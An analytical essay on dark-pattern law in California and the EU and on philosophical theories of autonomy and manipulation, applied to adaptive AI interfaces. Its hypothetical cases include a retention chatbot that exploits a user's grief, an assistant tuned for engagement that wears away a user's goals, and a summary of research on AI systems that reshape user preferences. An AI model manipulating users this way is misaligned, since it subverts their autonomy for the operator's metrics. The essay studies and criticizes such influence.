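# Telling Persuasion from Autonomy-Subverting Influence in Adaptive AI Interfaces

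## The legal standard and the interfaces it must now judge

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some designers and regulators now prefer the term "deceptive pattern". Well-known examples include the pre-ticked box, the countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads, and the cancel link several menus deep. California and other US states define dark patterns in their privacy laws, and the European Union has related rules in its platform law and its AI law. Lawmakers wrote the American definition for fixed screens, which an official can photograph and compare with a fairer version. Many interfaces are no longer fixed, because an AI system selects or writes what each user sees.

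Suppose a subscriber to a music service opens the help window and types that she wants to cancel. An AI assistant answers, with access to her three years of listening, her forty playlists, and the record of an attempt to cancel last winter that she dropped after accepting a discount. It uses this history to write its reply. It tells her that cancelling will delete her playlists, including the one she made for her father's funeral. It offers her three months at half price, or a year if she also lets the company share her listening history with its partners. A link to finish cancelling is below the offer.

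Parts of this reply look unobjectionable. If the playlists really will disappear, she would want to know, and a discount is a reason to stay. The mention of the funeral is harder to judge, because it adds emotional force to the warning but no information. Another subscriber who cancels in the same minute gets a different text, perhaps with no offer. An official who suspects that the service impaired this woman's choice has no standard screen to photograph and no obvious fairer version to compare with the reply.

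### From a designer's term to a legal definition

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010 and set up a website to collect examples. The term reached the US Congress in April 2019, when Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. The bill would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from seeking consent or personal data through any design whose "purpose or substantial effect" was to undermine people's autonomy or their ability to decide and choose for themselves. It would also have required these services to get informed consent before sorting users into groups for behavioural experiments. Congress did not pass the bill.

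Its wording survived in California. The drafters of the California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in November 2020, kept "substantial effect" and dropped "purpose". The statute defines a dark pattern as a user interface that someone has "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" any of three things: "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Colorado and Connecticut use the same definition, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Automated User Interfaces*, a law firm's guide for companies that let AI models build their interfaces. This legal test is the substantial-effect standard, and it has five elements:

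- A user interface. The definition does not mention screens, so a chat window seems to fit. It is less obvious whether each sentence that appears in the window is part of the interface too.
- Designed or manipulated. Somebody must have shaped the interface. In the music service's case no employee wrote the reply, although employees chose the model, its instructions and the data it could use.
- Substantial effect. An attempt that moves nobody falls outside the definition, and so does a trivial effect. The statute gives no figure for how large the effect must be.
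- Subverting or impairing. Either is enough. In ordinary usage, to subvert a decision is to turn it against the person who makes it, and to impair it is to make it worse or harder.
- Autonomy, decision-making or choice. The "or" matters here as well. A user can press exactly the button she meant to press, with her choice intact in that narrow sense, after false information has spoiled the decision behind it.

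The main legal consequence is that, under the California privacy statute, agreement a business obtains through dark patterns does not count as consent. If the subscriber agrees to share her listening history because of a dark pattern, the company has no valid permission. The statute governs personal data, so it directly covers the data-sharing offer but not the cancellation. For the cancellation, an American regulator would turn to other law, such as California's automatic renewal statute or the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The privacy statute's definition of dark patterns is still general enough to describe both halves of the conversation, which is one reason to study it outside privacy law.

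California's privacy regulations fill in some of what the statute leaves open. Section 7004 requires plain language, easy execution and "symmetry in choice". Symmetry means the path to the more privacy-protective option may not be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less protective one. A banner that offers "Accept all" beside "More information" fails because refusing takes an extra step. A prompt that offers "Yes" and "Ask me later" also fails because it offers no way to refuse. Businesses also may not bundle choices so that the consumer has only one option, or put disruptive screens in front of an opt-out request. A design that breaks these rules "may be considered a dark pattern", so the regulator can argue from the design without first measuring its effect on users.

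None of these rules directly addresses the funeral playlist, though Colorado's come closer. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, they bar companies from presenting choices in ways that use guilt or shame, or that include gratuitous information to appeal to the consumer's emotions. The firm adds that the line between sales and emotional manipulation is thin, and advises its clients to watch this area closely.

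Under the California regulations, a business's intent is a factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern, but it is not decisive. If a business did not intend to impair choice but learns, from complaints for example, that its interface does so, and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business. Colorado adds that common use of a design in the industry does not show that the design is acceptable. For a company whose model writes the retention messages, the rule on knowledge is probably the most important. Even if nobody at the music service wanted the assistant to bring up a funeral, leaving two hundred complaints about such messages unanswered could be enough to make the interface a dark pattern.

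### Three European provisions compared with California's

European law has no single counterpart to the California definition. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online intermediaries) and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act already apply. The European Commission proposed a third provision, Article 10 of a Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026.

| Provision | Who must comply | Intent, effect or harm? | Status in December 2026 |
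|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy law, definition of a dark pattern | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds that handle Californians' personal data | Substantial effect. Intent is a factor but not a requirement. No harm needed | In force since January 2023 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms. Search engines fall outside it | An interface that deceives, manipulates, or materially distorts or impairs free and informed decisions. No intent or harm needed | Applies to all covered platforms since February 2024 |
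| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who markets, puts into service or uses an AI system in the EU | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, with the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, plus significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | Applies since February 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Every trader with an online interface who targets EU consumers | Likelihood of deceiving, manipulating or otherwise materially distorting economic behaviour. No intent or harm needed | Proposal. It would apply 12 months after entry into force |

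Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is the closest counterpart to the California definition, but its scope is much narrower than its wording suggests. It applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A service that streams licensed recordings to subscribers would not normally qualify. Even for platforms, the article excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, and those laws cover many of the practices designers call dark patterns.

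The AI Act provision, by contrast, covers any AI system, including the music assistant, but sets a high threshold. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, the person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. A few more months of an unwanted subscription would hardly qualify. An effect can satisfy the clause in place of an objective, and under the Act's recitals a provider need not have intended the harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce intent. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025, a proposal to simplify the AI Act, left this clause unchanged.

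Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill much of the space between the two. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording follows Article 25 closely, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, regardless of business model, and so close a gap that the Digital Services Act deliberately left open. Because Article 10 requires only that deception or manipulation be "likely", a European authority could argue from the design to its probable effect, whereas a California regulator who relies on the definition alone has to show an effect. Arguing from the design is easier when the interface appeared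 once, to one person.

### The blacklist and the fines

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly, replacing 27 national versions. The regulation would also cover offline selling.

Besides the general prohibition, the proposal includes a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in the Czech trade-press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the full list of forbidden practices has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. Dolejš names three of the ten: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Stanciuc (2026),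 in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Some of these designs are plainly specific to screens, but others carry over to dialogue fairly easily, especially presenting refusal as the wrong choice.

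Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, defends having a blacklist alongside a general prohibition that covers the same ground, citing experience with existing consumer law. That law often prohibited deceptive design already, but regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the practices spread anyway. A list sets clear boundaries, but designers can work around it. The proposal addresses this in two ways. Article 29 would forbid conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital chapter, and the Commission could extend the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the law.

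Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the delegated power and would let the Commission update the whole blacklist, not only its digital part. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional argument, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and an outright ban may well be one.

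Article 3(3) of the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which Sibony and colleagues read as a clarification of existing law. An assistant that keeps someone talking could then distort their economic behaviour even if they never buy anything. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions, but mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies could use the switch as a convenient defence for manipulation, and asks how Article 17 fits with the general prohibition, a question the proposal leaves open.

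The music service would also be subject to more specific rules. Stanciuc reports that consumers would be able to cancel online in a few clicks and would keep a right to reach a human. The assistant's reply might comply with those rules and still fail Article 10, because a working cancel link does not make the text above it acceptable.

Under the proposal, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. For coordinated cases that national authorities handle, member states would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where no turnover figures exist. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission can currently only help national authorities coordinate such cases and cannot enforce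 the rules itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to discuss the proposal and can change it.

### What ChatGPT's designation does and does not add

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to enter that tier, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The designation does not make Article 25 apply to how ChatGPT talks to its users, because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Article 25 binds only online platforms.

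The designation does bring duties about risk, which OpenAI must meet by January 2027. Those listed in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* include assessing and mitigating systemic risks to minors, to users' physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also lists independent audits, data access for outside researchers, transparency reports and a public repository of advertisements. The repository matters because OpenAI announced a few weeks before the designation that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

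It is not settled how far these duties extend to ordinary conversation. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but much of what people do with the chatbot involves no web search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Article 34 as a possible basis for covering conversation. It requires a provider to assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. If so, OpenAI would have to assess whether its conversational design puts users under pressure and, if it does, reduce that risk. This duty to manage risk across a whole service is weaker than a ban that a user or an authority can invoke against a particular exchange. Article 10 would create such a ban if the legislature adopts it.

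### Adaptive interfaces and the tests that tune them

An adaptive interface changes its content, layout or wording based on data about the user. Designers keep much more control over some of these interfaces than over others.

In a personalised interface, people design the parts and software chooses among them. Netflix's home page, for example, differs from viewer to viewer in the titles on offer, their order, and the picture that advertises a given film. An investigator could in principle ask for all the pictures and the rule that assigns them.

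A generated interface has no fixed set of screens, because an AI model composes each screen or page at the moment of use. In November 2025 Google introduced such a feature, called "dynamic view", in its Gemini app. The model writes the code for a small interactive page in response to the user's request. Two people who ask for help choosing a mortgage may get different buttons, defaults and orderings of options, and no designer has seen either page. ArentFox Schiff tells companies that human review of every output is not feasible at this scale. It recommends regularly checking a representative sample and closely monitoring complaints, refund requests and cancellations.

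A conversational agent deals with the user through dialogue. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and the category also includes shopping assistants and AI companions, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant. The layout of a chat window hardly changes, so the older concern with button size and colour mostly doesn't apply. The wording, however, changes in response to what the user has just written. These kinds of interface overlap. The music service's assistant, for example, is a conversational agent that also personalises and generates.

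Companies usually decide which version of an interface to keep by running a randomised comparison, or A/B test. Suppose 100,000 subscribers ask the music service to cancel in one month, and software randomly assigns half to group A and half to group B. Group A gets a plain confirmation link, and group B gets the reply that the assistant composes from each subscriber's history. A month later, 20% of group A and 32% of group B still subscribe. Because assignment was random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference of 12 percentage points estimates the average effect of the composed reply.

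Chance alone could produce a small gap, so analysts compare the gap with its standard error. For two groups of size n, the standard error is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares that stay in groups A and B. With these numbers it is about 0.27 percentage points, far too small for chance to account for a gap of 12 percentage points.

The company then makes the better-performing version its new standard and tests the next idea against it. Many firms automate this step with a bandit algorithm, which sends more and more users to whichever version is doing best. A contextual bandit does this separately for different kinds of user. When a model writes the messages, the company tests different instructions to the model, or different models, rather than different screens, and each version produces thousands of different replies.

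The outcome of this procedure depends on how success is measured. If the measure is the share of subscribers who stay, a woman who stayed because half price suited her counts the same as one who stayed because she could not face deleting the funeral playlist. Over enough rounds, the assistant may start mentioning funerals to people who have had one, even though nobody decided it should. However, the test leaves a record of how far the composed reply moved people compared with a plain link, which is close to what a regulator must establish under the substantial-effect standard. A company that has seen this figure will also find it harder to plead ignorance under California's rule on knowledge.

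## What it means for a choice to be autonomous

The share of subscribers who stay does not show whether they stayed autonomously. None of the statutes that use the substantial-effect standard defines autonomy. It is more useful to treat "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice" as three separate things, because an interface can impair one without affecting the others, although a court could read them as loose terms for the same thing.

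### Choice, decision-making and autonomy

Suppose the subscriber from the music service has decided to cancel, and the service has put the cancel link in pale grey under a large button marked "Continue". She presses the button, thinking it continues the cancellation, and stays subscribed. She knew what she wanted and had good reasons for it, but the interface impaired her choice by giving her something else. *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) gives the example of a free trial that hides a renewing subscription and then makes it difficult or impossible to leave.

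Now suppose that the link is easy to find, but the assistant tells her that cancelling will delete her playlists immediately, when the service keeps them for a year. She presses "Keep my plan" and gets the outcome she intended, but the false claim impaired the decision-making that led to her choice.

In a third case, another subscriber joined to find pieces to learn on the piano and said so when he signed up. The service tunes its assistant to increase listening hours, and the assistant detects that he listens longer to ambient playlists. Each week it suggests a few more of them and a little less sheet music. Its descriptions are accurate, and he can skip any suggestion. After eight months he has stopped playing, doesn't miss it, and spends his evenings listening. The service never blocked or misled him, so if it impaired anything, it was his autonomy.

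The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom concerns a person's ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her to act are independent and her own. The philosopher John Christman observes in a footnote to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that hypnosis and subliminal messages make a person prefer to do something without stopping her from doing anything.

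Autonomy can describe a whole person or a single motive. The Encyclopedia's example is the addicted smoker, who is generally autonomous but, in some cases, helpless about cigarettes. A dark-pattern case needs only the narrower sense. A regulator can say that an assistant subverted the pianist's autonomy over his evenings without claiming that he is unfit to run his life.

### Endorsing one's own desires

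Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", summarized in lecture notes from Pomona College, gives one influential answer. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

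Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on that craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a force that he does not regard as his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but never considers whether he wants to act on it.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, applies a similar idea to autonomy. He holds that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them and accept those influences as their own. On this account, an interface subverts autonomy when it gets people to act on desires they would rather not be moved by. Much compulsive app use fits this description. Someone who deletes a video app on Sunday, reinstalls it on Tuesday and is disgusted with himself on both days is in roughly the same position as the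 unwilling addict.

The account has trouble with a system that shapes a person's endorsement of a desire as well as the desire itself. A betting app's assistant might congratulate a customer on his nerve, week after week, until he is proud of being a man who bets. He would then resemble the willing addict, a third figure in Frankfurt's essay, who is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt concedes that this addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it, but holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will". The Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with each other. Dworkin answers that identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. Without some such condition, an interface could shape both the desire and its endorsement without counting as subverting autonomy.

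Checking the endorsement against an even higher-order desire does not help much because, as the Encyclopedia explains, that judgement would need checking too, and so on without end.

### A history the person would not reject

Christman looks instead at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

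- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
- factors that inhibit self-reflection did not produce this lack of resistance;
- her self-reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The test is deliberately subjective. Christman argues that for any process a critic says destroys autonomy, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her.

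On this account, an influence subverts a person's autonomy if it cultivates a desire through a process she would have resisted had she seen it, or if it weakens the reflection that would have let her see it. The account suits adaptive interfaces fairly well because a company may have logs of what its assistant suggested, when it did so, and what it was tuned to achieve, whereas nobody can go back and observe how a person's childhood shaped her desires.

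The account has trouble with old desires that an interface exploits in the present. Suppose a woman took up online poker years ago, after some thought, and still likes it. The site's software has detected that she plays badly when tired, and it sends her a bonus at two in the morning after a loss. Nothing is wrong with how her desire to play developed, so it meets all three conditions, even though she can hardly think about it sensibly at that hour. Mele makes the general point that the rationality condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well, which would help with the poker case.

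### Independence and adequate options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz starts with a person's life as a whole, describing an autonomous person in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as "part author of his own life". According to Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Raz thinks this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

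Two of Raz's characters make choices but are not autonomous because their options are inadequate. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive. Autonomy also requires independence, which a person can lose when someone subjects their will to another's, even if no options are removed. Raz holds that manipulation does this, though what counts as manipulation is disputed. Natural conditions and intentional interference can leave two people in identical situations, but only the interference always invades autonomy.

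An interface would therefore subvert autonomy if it subjected the user's will to the company's or left the user without worthwhile options. A cancellation page that offers six kinds of discount but no way to cancel does both to some degree.

Raz's emphasis on intentional interference fits the substantial-effect standard poorly, because that standard does not require intent. In the pianist's case, nobody at the company decided that he should stop playing. Employees chose listening hours as the target, and tuning the system to increase them led him to stop. If independence means freedom from another person's will, it is hard to say whose will he was subject to. One could answer that he was subject to the company's wish for more listening hours, which is a loose but probably still acceptable use of the idea.

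### When the user is glad of the change

Suppose the pianist tells an investigator that he is happier now, that the piano was mostly a source of guilt, and that the playlists are the best part of his day. He endorses his desires, so on the simplest version of the first account, his choice is autonomous.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why the question of what makes a choice autonomous should stay open. Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a total score, Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which adds up how good each step was, given the situation sₜ, the system's action aₜ and the situation that followed, sₜ₊₁. This formula uses one fixed standard of "good". Carroll and colleagues instead write R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's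 actions change θ. The designer must then decide which θ to use for scoring.

The main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates every exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time, the influence pays off from the third step, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. If the system scores every step by his final state of mind, the influence pays off immediately, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion and the −100 no longer counts.

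If we ask the pianist today, we judge the influence by his final state of mind. His answer is sincere, but the influence we are investigating helped to produce it, and would have produced a similar answer even if it had harmed him. The system would not need a plan to deceive him. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

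Judging influence by the person's earlier preferences also has problems. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. A therapy chatbot that always deferred to a client's initial views would encourage the thought patterns that brought the client to therapy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious requires that the person would rate the system at least as highly as its doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could reach, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

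Their formal analysis also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a system that introduces a man to opera, which he hates at first and then loves. Most people would find that influence harmless or welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is hard to avoid judging whether influence is good or bad, and that people may seek education and therapy mainly to be influenced.

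The pianist's present approval is some evidence that his choice was autonomous, but it is weaker than it looks. It would be stronger if he still approved in an endorsement test, which first tells him how the assistant influenced him. Even then it would not be conclusive, because, as Christman warns, conditioning can be strong enough to persist after a person learns its source. It would also help to know what he would have said in the first week if the service had told him that it tuned the assistant for listening hours and that people like him tended to give up the piano. Since plenty of adults give up the piano without any help, it would also help to know what happened to similar learners who had only a search box. If most of those learners still play, and he would have objected at the start, there is a fairly good case that the assistant subverted his autonomy, whatever he says now.

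### Defaults and advertisements shape preferences too

A sceptic will object that this argument would also condemn ordinary influence. Supermarkets put the water at the far end of the shop and the sweets by the till, as Lechevalier points out, and advertising exists to make people want things. Some influence is also unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of a surgeon who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures must still give one first. Some defenders of nudges, small design changes that steer people without removing options, conclude that deliberately framing a decision one way is not manipulative.

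The objection succeeds against the view that every change of preference is a loss of autonomy, but none of the three accounts includes that view. The Encyclopedia is rightly wary of the conclusion about framing, because having to choose some order does not make all orders equally acceptable. Two surgeons may say the same words but lead with the survival figure for different reasons, one because it is clearer and the other because the theatre has an empty slot on Thursday.

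In a comment under the forum post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a reader turns something like this difference into a test. Influence is manipulation if it steers a person towards the same action whatever the person would have preferred. The test is rough, but it sorts the cases reasonably well. An assistant tuned to increase listening hours would have tried to get the pianist to spend his evenings in much the same way if he had been a cellist or had wanted to listen less, whereas a good teacher would have guided those three people differently.

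Sweets by the till also fail this test, because they are there for everybody, but they are less likely than an adaptive interface to have a substantial effect. Shoppers see the same sweets on every visit and learn to expect them. An adaptive interface can drop whatever did not work on a particular person and try something else the next day. A regulator would still have to show that the interface had a substantial effect.

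### The charge of paternalism

If officials may say that a contented man's wants are not really his own, they have a reason to overrule him. Respect for autonomy ordinarily protects adults from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, and notes that people who lack it, such as young children, invite paternalistic interference. The more an account requires for autonomy, the fewer people it protects. Holroyd argues in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* that accounts that make certain social relations necessary for autonomy cannot identify the people who ought to be safe from hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices for the person's own good.

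Raz's account has a different weakness. It holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so a person who loses bad options loses nothing that matters. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choice. A regulator who followed Raz closely might also start judging whether pastimes such as listening to ambient playlists are worthwhile, and most people don't want a privacy agency to make that judgment.

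Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, replies that an account of autonomy may contain values as long as reasonable people can accept them. That seems right, but the dark-pattern standard can work with fewer values. Christman's conditions concern how a desire arose, not what it is for, so an official can apply them without judging whether the thing desired, such as a piano, is worth wanting.

The standard also regulates the company without letting officials decide how the user spends his time. If the pianist wins his case, he can still listen every evening. California's privacy law would at most void his consent to something like sharing his listening history, and if he really wants to share it, he can take a minute to agree again on a fair screen.

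Companies can be paternalists too. In a later article on paternalism, Christman criticizes the usual debate for taking the person's autonomy as given and overlooking how the paternalist's conduct affects it. An assistant that withholds discouraging news from a user because it predicts he will be happier without it leaves him less able to judge for himself. A regulator could do some of the same damage by requiring so many warnings that people stop reading them.

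Paternalism is almost as much of a concern in cases like Alice's, where the user asked to be influenced. If the law always gave priority to her latest wish, no assistant could help her keep a resolution, but always giving priority to her earlier wish would let software overrule an adult's choice of dinner. An assistant could avoid some of this problem by asking her, when she makes the first request, what it should do if she changes her mind.

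## How persuasion differs from manipulation, deception and coercion

Asking Alice in advance settles whether her assistant may influence her, but not how it may do so. When she orders a pizza in March, it could remind her what she resolved in January and why. It could also invent a hygiene scandal at the pizzeria, threaten to tell her sister, or say how disappointed it will be. Philosophers would call the reminder rational persuasion, the invented scandal deception, and the threat coercion. The show of disappointment is probably manipulation, which is by far the hardest of the four to define.

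### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudges

Rational persuasion is influence by true and relevant reasons that the person can weigh and reject. It can involve emotion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue that sound deliberation takes relevant feelings into account, so a reminder that makes someone a little afraid for their heart can still be rational persuasion. They add that rational persuasion can do harm. For example, someone might use good arguments to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

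Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A lie is the most direct way to do this, but a true statement can work too. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of an airline ticket that costs "just $199", plus unmentioned fees that bring the total to $299. The requirement of intention is awkward to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues quote another definition without that requirement, in which deception is the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

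Coercion is the threat or use of force. Sunstein would also call it coercion when an employer threatens to fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually obvious, since a threat only works on someone who knows about it.

Joseph Raz writes, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Coercion therefore mainly threatens people's choices rather than how they make them. This distinction is a better starting point than defining manipulation as everything between rational persuasion and coercion, because that definition would include wearing a good suit to a job interview.

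Nudges do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, meant it for influences that help people make better choices. A calorie label is a nudge that comes close to rational persuasion. But placing salad at eye level or making clean energy the default tariff can change what people choose without giving them a reason to choose it. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

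The Encyclopedia answers the defence that some influence is unavoidable with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers are bound to bump into each other. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, defends nudges more narrowly, arguing that a convincing ethical objection is less likely when a nudge has a legitimate purpose, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. A retention assistant would seldom meet these conditions. It may use the same techniques as a nudge, but the company tunes it to keep subscribers, whether or not staying is better for them.

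### Four accounts of manipulation

In everyday speech, people use the word "manipulation" for flattery, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and emotional blackmail, among other things. Each of the following accounts is an attempt to identify what most of these have in common.

**Hidden influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, wrote with digital technology in mind. On their account, a company manipulates a customer if:

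- it intentionally influences her decision;
- the influence is hidden, meaning that she is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it;
- the influence works by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions.

Their companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a case that meets all three conditions fairly clearly. Journalists had found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". The teenager sees the advertisement but doesn't know why it appeared at that moment.

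However, many familiar kinds of manipulation are not hidden. A guilt trip is hard to miss, and nagging works only if the target notices it. Some philosophers who favour a covertness condition reply that the manipulator's intention is what stays hidden. Iago does hide his intention by posing as Othello's friend, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not. Gregory Whitfield weakens the condition further, requiring only that manipulators can plausibly deny their intentions, but the Encyclopedia expresses doubt that even this covers nagging and peer pressure.

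Adaptive interfaces strengthen the case for defining manipulation as hidden influence. A subscriber can see that a message is meant to make her feel guilty without seeing that the service chose guilt because people with her history tend to give in to it. Whether telling her about that choice would solve the problem is a separate question.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) proposed that a statement or action is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. This is the definition's only condition, so manipulation does not have to be hidden, and guilt trips count.

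However, the definition may cover too much. One test case in Sunstein's 2025 book is a government that requires frightening pictures of sick people on cigarette packets. Most smokers already know the facts, so the pictures work mainly through fear, yet many people would not call them manipulative. A defender of the definition could point to the word "sufficiently", since the fear concerns a real and relevant danger and the smoker can still think it over. This defence is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the meaning of that word, which nobody has defined.

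Sunstein's more recent definition is narrower. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a kind of trickery that shows no respect for people's ability to think a choice over and make it themselves. This excludes the cigarette pictures, since they trick nobody, but it may also exclude clear cases of manipulation, including his own example. He tells the interviewer that he spent 15 years on the book, that he will be sad and dispirited if people dislike it, and that he has two children and two dogs and doesn't know how he will cope. He then says that this was an act of manipulation. It plainly was, but it is hard to find the trick in it, because if he really would be sad, he has only put pressure on his audience openly.

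Sunstein would probably not be very troubled by this. He gives two quite different accounts of manipulation in the book and doubts that any single definition will cover every case. His aim is partly legal. In the chapter *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, he warns that a legal right against manipulation could easily be too vague or too broad, and he recommends starting with bans on the most egregious practices, for which an approximate definition may be enough.

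**Induced mistakes.** The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. The funeral playlist is a fairly good example of misdirected attention. The playlist exists and the warning is true, but the assistant directs the subscriber's attention to her father's death when she is deciding about a monthly fee.

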